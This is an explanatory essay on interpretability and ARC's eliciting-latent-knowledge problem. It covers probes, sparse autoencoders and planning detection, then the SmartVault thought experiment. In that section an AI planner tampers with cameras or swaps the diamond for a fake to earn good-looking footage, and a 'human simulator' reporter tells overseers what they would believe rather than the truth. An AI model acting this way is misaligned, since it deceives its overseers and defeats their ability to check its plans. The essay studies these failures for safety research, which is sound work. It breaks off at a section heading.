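# Recognising a plan in activations without knowing the concepts a model uses

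## How a plan can be present in a network and go unrecognised

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers write the learning procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. One use of interpretability is auditing, in which a person or an AI agent (the auditor) inspects a model to find out what it is doing and why. An auditor who reads only the model's outputs may miss a plan that the model is following but has not put into words.

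An auditor can inspect every number that a network computes and still fail to recognise a plan, because the network may represent the plan in concepts for which the auditor has no word or measuring tool. A concept is a distinction that a person or model uses to describe situations, and an ontology is the whole set of concepts that a person or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's concepts do not correspond simply to those of its auditors. Finding the correspondence is called ontology identification.

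### Activations, features and concepts

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the list. The numbers that a network computes in this way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

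$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, the attention module (Attn) moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each token separately. The list at any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything that the layers so far have written into it.

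Reading the list one number at a time works badly because a single number often responds to several things that look unrelated to people. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than the list has numbers by overlapping them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread across the whole list. A feature is usually a direction $\phi_i$, meaning a fixed proportion between the numbers. The working assumption is that an activation $h$ is roughly a sum of these directions in varying amounts $\alpha_i$, so $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Barez and colleagues treat this as only an approximation, though a useful one, because some representations are known not to be linear.

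They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. But they say that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, and that few researchers have studied the others.

### Probes need the concept first

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of an English–French translation model carries information about the language of its input. To test this, an auditor collects sentences, labels each one English or French, runs them through the model and saves the activations. The auditor then trains a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the label from those activations alone. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the information is missing, the probe's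 error stays high.

Probing needs labelled data, which restricts it to concepts that researchers were already looking for and can define precisely enough to build good datasets, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Contrast-consistent search relaxes this requirement a little. It looks for an axis that separates statements from their negations, without labels for which ones are true, but it still needs data with clear positive and negative cases. An auditor who uses probes to look for a plan therefore has to guess what the plan is about before starting.

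A probe can also mislead when it predicts labels accurately. In one experiment, researchers took BERT, an early language model, and removed the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech. BERT still predicted words almost as well as before. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses this result to distinguish the claim that a model has a concept from the claim that a probe predicts a label.

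### Dictionaries need the name afterwards

A dictionary is the set of features or descriptions with which an auditor reads activations. Researchers can also have a program learn one, with no list of concepts to start from. The usual program is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few of many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations before describing their own SAEs for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

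$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

The activation $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant list $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that typically turns negative results into zero. This gives $f(x)$, a list of $m$ amounts, one per feature, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Each column of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each column by that feature's amount in $f(x)$, then adds the results and another constant list to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

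Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the amounts, and $\lambda$ sets its price. Take a toy activation of two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and leave the constants at zero. An SAE with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can rebuild it exactly in the amounts 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. An SAE that also has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ can rebuild it exactly from that one direction in the amount 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training favours a dictionary with a separate entry for this pattern, provided the pattern recurs often enough to earn one. (Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could cut the penalty by shrinking the amounts and stretching the directions.)

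In practice there are many variants. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active features at a time. They penalised the number of active features directly instead of the sum of their amounts. One of their measures of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

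$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect copy has an FVE of 1. Both the training loss and the FVE are averages over a large body of text, so an SAE can omit a pattern that turns up once in a million activations with almost no effect on either. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the model represents something the dictionary has no entry for. Even dictionaries with millions of features have such gaps. Barez and colleagues therefore caution that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a simplified stand-in for the model, such as an SAE, does not show that the model has none.

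The equations for an SAE don't refer to people or their words, so training produces numbered directions, or features, and the auditor has to work out what each one stands for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a language model texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and the model proposes a concept that the strong ones share. A language model then marks further texts for that concept, and the researchers measure how well its marks agree with the feature's real values.

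Peng and colleagues use the difference to explain why SAEs have done well at finding concepts that nobody had specified, even though they did worse than simple methods at detecting or steering towards concepts chosen in advance in two large comparisons. A researcher must give a probe a concept to look for, but an SAE outputs concepts without being given any, which helps an auditor who does not know what to look for. This advantage has a limit. A footnote in their paper explains that "unknown" means the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, and the concept may be a familiar one once it appears. Their working definition of a concept also relies on a description in natural language, so a feature with no good description gets a poor score or a wrong label.

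Auditors can mislabel features. Sharkey and colleagues warn that naming a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly relies on what people already believe, and may lead them to see their own concepts in a model that uses different ones. They cite work on BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. People can find plausible explanations even for directions picked arbitrarily. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that many SAE features do not map cleanly onto human categories, and that a tidy label does not establish what a feature does in the computation. The auditor's vocabulary therefore limits the probe before any activation is read, and the dictionary when its features are named.

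### What makes a representation a plan

For an auditor's purposes, a plan is an internal representation of future steps or a future outcome that helps determine what the model does now. This definition is functional, so a model can have a plan without inner speech or awareness.

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) turns this into a test for language models. A representation of a future word counts as a plan if it causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. Their simplest case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, although "a" is the more common article. Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. In that model, they found features for accountants that were active before the article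 appeared. When they set planning features like these to zero, the model became less likely to choose the correct "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the correct article became more likely.

The second half of the test excludes many cases. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", but the word "is" would come next in any case, so nothing in the present depends on the outcome. Similarly, if a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its outputs many steps ahead even though the model has no plan.

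*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar pair of requirements, which rely on the model's vocabulary from the start. An SAE feature counts as encoding a future token if its direction, passed through the model's output stage, strongly promotes that token. This is a sensible way to find planned words, but it would miss a plan whose content matches no single token, however much that plan shaped the model's behaviour.

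### Present, decoded, matched, understood

Suppose a delivery van follows a route from a dispatch computer. The computer stores each stop as a pair of numbers, the driving time from the depot and the driving time from the river bridge at that hour of the day, and it stores no streets. An inspector has a complete printout of the computer's memory and an ordinary street map.

The route is present in the memory if those numbers determine where the van goes, so that changing a pair sends it somewhere else. This is true whether or not the inspector can understand the printout.

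A method has decoded the route when it extracts from the printout information that predicts something about the van. The inspector might compare a month of printouts with the fuel log and discover that a certain pair of numbers predicts how late the van will return. She can find and use this regularity without knowing that the numbers refer to places.

To match something the computer stores, she has to link it to a concept she already has. She may work out that the pair (12, 7) at nine in the morning is the corner of Mill Lane and Station Road. Some of what the computer stores may have no such link. For example, all the doors within twelve minutes of the depot form a ragged patch across forty streets that changes shape at rush hour. No street map has a name for this patch, so she could draw it or invent a word for it, but she could not look it up.

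Even after matching every stop to a street corner, the inspector may not recognise the list as a plan. It could be a record of yesterday's trips, a register of customers, or a list of roads to avoid. She recognises it as a plan once she knows that the van has yet to visit these places and that the list is determining its turns now.

Research on real networks has found an example of each kind of failure. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At certain places in the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count easily, but it no longer affected the answer. The SAE features that resist description have been decoded but not matched to a known concept.

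The accountant features show how an auditor can match a feature to a concept without understanding its role. Hanna and Ameisen remark that these features appear simply to represent the planned word and are not specific to planning. An auditor who found one in a feature dictionary would correctly label it "accountants", but the label would give no reason to suspect that the feature was influencing the sentence. The auditor could discover that only by checking when the feature activates and how it affects "an".

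Decoding can also suggest a plan where there is none, as with the model that counts in twos. But probes can't predict distant tokens well in all text. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the accuracy of linear probes predicting upcoming tokens in general text fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did about as well as a baseline that used only token frequencies. Long-range success on a particular task is therefore a reason to look for a plan there, but it takes an intervention to show whether the model uses the information the probe decoded. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this kind of test in general, in which researchers remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected.

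### Why a complete record is not enough

The difficulty can be set out as an argument.

1. A model that acts on a plan must compute with information about that plan.
2. The auditor can record every activation that the model computes.
3. So information about the plan is in the auditor's record.
4. To recognise the plan, the auditor also needs a map from activations to concepts that the auditor has.
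5. Neither the model's use of the plan nor the completeness of the record supplies that map.

The opening premise follows almost directly from the functional definition. It does not cover behaviour that only looks planned. For example, a game player that had memorised a good reply to every position might seem to be pursuing a strategy, but it would contain no plan for an auditor to miss.

An auditor who has the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its inputs can record every activation by rerunning the arithmetic. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, and it is impossible for an outsider who can only send the model messages. If the model carries part of its plan from one step to the next in written notes, the auditor has to keep those too. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) observes that researchers already have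 the exact computation of any network they run, and that nobody regards this as understanding the network.

The hard part is finding the map from activations to statements people can understand. The later layers of the network compute the model's next action as a function $F(a)$ of the recorded activations $a$, and the auditor has $F$ because it is part of the network. But the auditor needs a different function $T(a)$, whose values are statements such as "the van will stop at Mill Lane". The auditor can try to learn $T$ from examples that pair activations with statements known to be true, but many candidates for $T$ will agree on all of these examples and disagree on a new one. The plans that matter most may also be the ones for which nobody can supply a true statement to learn from. Work on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to extract a model's knowledge in human terms, addresses this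 problem directly.

The argument shows only that access to the whole computation does not guarantee recognition, and that something else is needed. It does not show that $T$ is impossible to find, or even always hard to find, since the auditor's ordinary concepts may fit a given model well enough. Two objections concern possible sources of what is missing.

### Two objections

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human concepts along with human words, and the auditor's vocabulary would then be the right one from the start. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there is some truth in a version of this idea, that learning a language may simply be learning the ontology it contains. But it distinguishes between kinds of concept. It predicts that even very advanced systems will keep something like our concepts of dogs, chairs and people, since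 there may be no better way to sort such things. It argues that alien concepts are far more likely in theoretical subjects such as physics, and in specialised activities that generate their own categories, as chess does.

There is some direct evidence that models don't always use human words as humans do. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained one new word so that asking for that kind of answer produced a single sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" instead of using the new word, the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Few English speakers would take "lack"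 to mean "brief". Still, this is one odd synonym that a person understands once it is pointed out, so it is far from an example of a plan that nobody can read.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that as models improve, those that surpass people at a task will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what those models do. Barez and colleagues report fair support for the idea that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, and weaker support for the idea that they arrive at the same internal representations, but neither finding would show that networks converge on human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues do allow that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and clumsy. If so, an auditor with enough effort and resources could overcome the mismatch.

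The other objection is that the auditor can recognise a plan by its effects, without a translation. Steering means changing activations during a run and watching how the behaviour changes, which can be done without naming what the activations represent. The inspector could alter one pair of numbers at a time and see where the van goes. Since a plan is defined by what it does, its effects look like the right kind of evidence, and Hanna and Ameisen's test depends on them.

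But an auditor has to choose which activations to change, out of a very large number, and which behaviour to watch. Hanna and Ameisen could find the accountant features because they had written the prompt and knew which word was coming. A plan that takes effect only under rare conditions may have no visible effect in the auditor's trials. An effect also shows only that an activation matters, not what it represents. The image-model study reports that its interventions identified the activations that changed the count but did not show whether they carried the count itself or some intermediate signal.

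Both objections can be tested. If language models get their concepts from human text, ordinary words should describe much of what a model such as Anthropic's Claude represents, and the worst mismatches should be in networks that learned from games or arithmetic. If a plan's effects are enough to identify it, auditors should be able to find the plan by intervening on the network before they have any concept of the plan's content. Experiments on both kinds of network provide evidence about these predictions.

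## The SmartVault: translating a machine's model of the world into ours

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it has inferred about the world, including facts its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded that year. The auditor lacks a map from activations to human statements, and the paper's thought experiment requires such a map for only one statement, that a diamond is where it should be.

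### A diamond that is safe on camera

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, devices that let a computer act on the building and anyone in it. The owner cannot work out how to combine the actuators to stop a clever thief, so she trains an AI to do it.

The AI contains a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People watch samples of predicted footage and judge how good each outcome looks, and a second network learns to imitate their judgements. A planner then searches over action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second network scores highest.

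The planner's score depends on the camera footage, not on whether the diamond is safe. Swapping the diamond for a good fake produces the same footage as protecting it, so the planner has no reason to avoid the swap, and will choose it if the fake shows up more reliably on camera. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system, and a capable enough planner might still get round them all.

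The owner can print the plan as a list of actuator settings, but she can't tell from the list what will happen to the diamond. The predictor has presumably computed this, because once someone puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage depends on the screen, and a network with no information about the screen could not predict the footage correctly. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a component that learns to answer questions in ordinary language from the predictor's internal state. If its answer is that the diamond has left the pedestal, the owner can reject the plan without finding out how the trick works.

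People can label training examples only where they know what happened. The simplest strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, train the reporter on those cases, and hope it still answers correctly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works very simply, by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, together with rules that give the probabilities. Inference means using the known values of some variables to work out how likely each possible value of the others is. The predictor takes the early footage and the actions as known, infers everything else, and reads off the later footage. The people who label the examples also have a Bayes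 net, but with different variables.

Real networks are surely messier, but a method meant to work for any predictor has to work on this one too, and the mess is unlikely to make an honest reporter easier to train.

Suppose the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for every position $(x, y, z)$, whose value is whatever is at that position. The correct translation is a short procedure that searches the positions for the diamond and checks which human value covers its location. If the vault occupies the positions from $(0,0,0)$ to $(10,10,4)$ and the diamond is at $(5,5,1)$, the answer is "inside the SmartVault". A reporter that fills in every human variable this way is a direct translator.

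The rival is the human simulator, which ignores the variables for positions. It takes the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. In symbols, let $v_1$ be the early footage, $a$ the actions, $\hat v_2$ the predicted footage and $z$ the predictor's conclusions about its own variables. Let $c$ be the correct translation into human variables, $H$ human inference from what a person can see, and $A_q$ the rule by which a person answers question $q$ once the human variables have values. Then

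$$R_{\mathrm{direct}}(q) = A_q\big(c(z)\big), \qquad R_{\mathrm{sim}}(q) = A_q\big(H(v_1, a, \hat v_2)\big)$$

The training loss is the average penalty for answers that differ from the human labels. If the trainers label only cases that they understand, and the predicted footage is accurate, $c(z)$ and $H(v_1, a, \hat v_2)$ agree on everything that the questions ask about. Both reporters then reproduce every label and have the same loss. For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the cases might look like this:

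| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries off the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked photograph in front of the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera flawless false footage | none available | no | yes |

The reporters differ only in the bottom row, and that row can never be in the training data because nobody could label it correctly. If a trainer mislabels even one good fake, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator, because the simulator reproduces the wrong label and the translator does not.

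### Looking for better labels

ARC treats research on the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the strategy, because ARC wants a method that keeps working however capable models become. The breaker's example counts only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and there is good reason to think that it has the information to do better.

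Training on easy cases doesn't rule out the human simulator, so the builder next looks for labels from someone who knows more than an observer. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues, and then label the footage with what she really did. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A colleague watching the footage thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the colleague now gets this training case wrong.

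The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred flaws. It gets the operator's cases right whenever the predictor has detected the trick, but it still uses only human concepts. If the AI later exploits some fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people, this reporter will say the diamond is safe.

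So the builder tries to extend the human concepts, using AI assistants that might speed up science until people understood the transistors too. Researchers have proposed several ways of training such assistants safely, and Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that they work. But gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its loss, may pick up a regularity with far fewer resources than any process that has to make each step intelligible to a person. They compare training a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with training a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. The explainer could easily take more resources to train. ARC requires a solution that adds only a little to the resources needed to train the predictor, and within that limit people may never reach the concept that the AI is using.

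The builder's last attempt is to use gradient descent to choose the new human concepts as well. In imitative generalisation, a program learns to predict what forecasts people would make after a given change to their own Bayes net, and searches for the change that gives the best forecasts. A person then adopts the changed net, uses it to operate the vault and labels the results. If this works as hoped, the labels come from the best model of the world that the budget allows, and any reporter limited to older human concepts will get some of the labels wrong.

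The builder hopes the new net will add transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, but nothing in the search requires this. The net that forecasts best may have no node for a diamond, and a person who adopted it could label the footage and little else. This is the ontology mismatch counterexample. Similarly, an inspector who learned to think only in the delivery computer's driving times could predict exactly when the van would return but couldn't name the street it was on.

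### Ontology identification and its history

This counterexample isolates a special case of ELK that Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification. In this case, the network does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one.

In the standard example of a mismatch, taken from physics, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. The example is simple, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will look like this. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, and predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and a person might not recognise them as concepts. They point to large language models, in which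 researchers can identify some structures but fail to identify many others. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it is right, severe mismatches would be rarer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of what remains of the ELK problem. The other large difficulty it describes is that a network might learn to pursue goals or do further learning internally.

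The earliest account of the problem that Christiano and colleagues knew of was Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, published ten years earlier, in 2011. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world and its goals refer to things that the new model does not contain. De Blanc proposed a solution based on bisimulation, which matches the states of two systems so that matched states behave alike. Christiano and colleagues believe that a counterexample much like their own defeats it, though de Blanc had not claimed that it would work in every case.

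*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a version of the problem that removes several other difficulties. The task is to specify a machine that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Another Arbital page, *Ontology identification problem*, defines the goal precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even then, if the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects and the machine later discovers nuclear physics, it needs some way to identify which arrangements of protons, neutrons and electrons count as carbon atoms.

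In this older work, the goal must still apply after the agent's own model changes, sometimes in very strange circumstances. ELK starts with a network that gradient descent has already trained, and the aim is only to get good answers to straightforward questions. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report, describes the main contribution as a large set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

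### Penalising the wrong reporter

If two reporters give the same answers on all the available data, a builder can still tell them apart by how they compute those answers. A regulariser is a penalty $\Omega(R)$ on some property of the reporter's workings, so that training minimises

$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

Here $L$ is the question-answering loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $\Omega$. Since $L$ is equal for the direct translator and the human simulator, training will favour whichever has the smaller $\Omega$. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

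Penalising complexity looks like a promising way to favour a translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the human model has a fixed size, and the definitions get longer as the predictor's model becomes less like it. A reporter can easily count the people in a room if the predictor's model is made of solid objects. If the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields instead, each extra layer makes the translation longer, and eventually it may be longer than a description of how people think.

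The builder can penalise computing time instead, and the translator and simulator are then more closely matched. Translation might be slow if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, since almost any question could require looking at a great many of them. But the translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to do its own. Whether this helps depends on the training cases. If they are easy for human inference, the simulator runs quickly. If they are as hard as breaking a cipher, both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset between these extremes would work, and they considered this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

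Another penalty exploits the order in which the predictor computes things. A simulator needs the finished footage, but a translator can stop as soon as the predictor has settled where the diamond is. Suppose a thief puts up a false screen that tears an hour later. The translator can answer at the moment of the theft, while the simulator has to wait to see whether the tear will show. The builder therefore penalises reporters for reading values that the predictor computes late. The breaker responds with a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once she has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though she may still steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or what will happen to the diamond will say that the diamond is safe.

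A translator is also tied to one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give gibberish in any other net. The simulator works with every predictor that produces footage, so the builder can penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by carrying a description of its own predictor and answering nonsensically when given a different one. This adds very little to the simulator if the predictor is enormous but simple to describe, like a model of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

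The remaining proposal compares answers across inputs. If two burglaries are almost identical but only one leaves a visible trace, a simulator reports only that one, and people might notice the pattern. A bad reporter would then have to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this, and that it may take little computation because the checks depend mostly on the human model. They also say that this argument is far from conclusive.

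None of these penalties is enough in the worst case. If ARC had to act without a solution, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. ARC thinks a bad reporter would most likely fail by giving the answer a person would have given, so an alarm that a person would not have raised deserves attention even if only a few reporters raise it.

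Interpretability researchers face the same choice between candidate readings. If one neuron stood for the presence of a diamond, they could find it and check how it connects to the others. This is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the activations. If the function is more complicated than the predictor, the structure that researchers hoped to find in the predictor can effectively come from the function instead.

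### Whether people would recognise a correct translation

Christiano and colleagues were nevertheless fairly optimistic. In the mismatch counterexample, people could not have discovered the predictor's model by ordinary science within the budget, but understanding a model that already exists may be much easier. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code for their simulation of our universe, along with a renderer that shows us walking about. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might take us tens of thousands of years. With the running code to examine, we might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we had it.

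They did not count this as a solution, because they wanted to say what makes a correspondence correct for any net people might face. They were most excited about an approach based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at ten minutes past to usually still be there at eleven minutes past. A translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts, while a simulator's answers fit it because the simulator looks for a consistent story. Training might be able to reward consistency that arises for the right kind of reason, although they admitted they could not yet say exactly what a reason is.

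Their progress also encouraged them. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss at all that favoured the translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties did so in the simplest cases, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

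Part of the optimism comes from the modest goal of "narrow" ELK, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose that tiny machines in someone's brain determine which number between one and ten she picks "at random". If her questioner has no concept of such machines, the reporter may attribute the choice to chance. A successful reporter could therefore tell the owner that the diamond is gone without explaining how it disappeared. An auditor would then recognise a plan by its consequences in human terms, while the concepts that the plan uses remain untranslated.

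Later discussion raised a difficulty about recognising even this much. A translation can be wrong even when everything the trainers say is true under it. In logic, an interpretation assigns things to words, and a set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make them all true. Suppose the predictor has one variable for a diamond on the pedestal and another for a lamp, and that in every training case the lamp is on exactly when the diamond is there. A reporter that translates the lamp variable as "diamond" would get every label right. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either can point out a bad translation, but the trainers get no such correction from the predictor.

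More varied data would expose the lamp. It would be harder to detect a reporter that works out what the trainers would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation under which they are all true, and logicians have procedures for building one. Nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce such a reporter, and the construction seems unnecessary when the reporter could simply repeat the trainers' answer. Still, because such an interpretation can be built, agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a translation is right. One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on what interpretability experts say about particular pieces of the network, so that the labels depend on its internal structure, but the reporter would then copy any systematic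 mistakes the experts make.

The other later argument asks whether ontology identification can be automatic when the training data are narrow. Let $E_0$ be a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly, within a larger set $C$. Suppose that a method always yields a reporter that never says yes when the truth is no, and that correctly says yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Since every new yes is certain to be right, the trainers can add those cases to their data and run the method again:

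$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \cdots \subseteq C$$

If they can always find a predictor that contains the information they need, the process has no natural stopping point before $C$. It seems that a method that could reliably go a little beyond human labels could also reach $C$.

This looks too good to be true because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, the dog would seem healthy but would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the labels on the easy cases don't provide.

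The argument has not led to a proof of impossibility, and the chain of sets might approach a limit well short of $C$. A good reply to the argument is that narrow ELK restricts $C$ to cases in which the question already has a clear answer. A reporter could call the mirror-image dog unclear, and the planner could choose another plan. Defenders of the argument answer that a reporter would need to know about human values to tell which cases are unclear. The reply works for questions such as where an ordinary diamond is, but it leaves open how a reporter would recognise where its competence ends. Even a proof of impossibility would apply only to automatic methods, and people could still work out the correspondence themselves by studying a network piece by piece.

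### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since dropped most of the report's approaches. For a time its main hope for ELK was mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that arise in an abnormal way and does not try to translate them. ARC changed course again in 2025. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate such averages from the weights, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

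*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC has an estimation algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights. ARC plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that probability. If a harmful plan relied on a scientific fact that people did not know, the advice would contain that fact, and the estimate would take account of it without anyone having to put it into words. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

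The overview also gives a reason to start during training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a full record of its activations would not help an auditor, but a record of how training built the network might. Anomaly detection has mostly been set aside for now, and nobody has stated the hope behind it as a well-defined conjecture.

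Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's agenda depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Explanations might eventually let developers reward a model for the real causes of good-looking footage, which was the point of the SmartVault, but ARC has spent little time on this lately because it cannot yet find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

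## Othello and modular addition: networks that made sense only in the right terms

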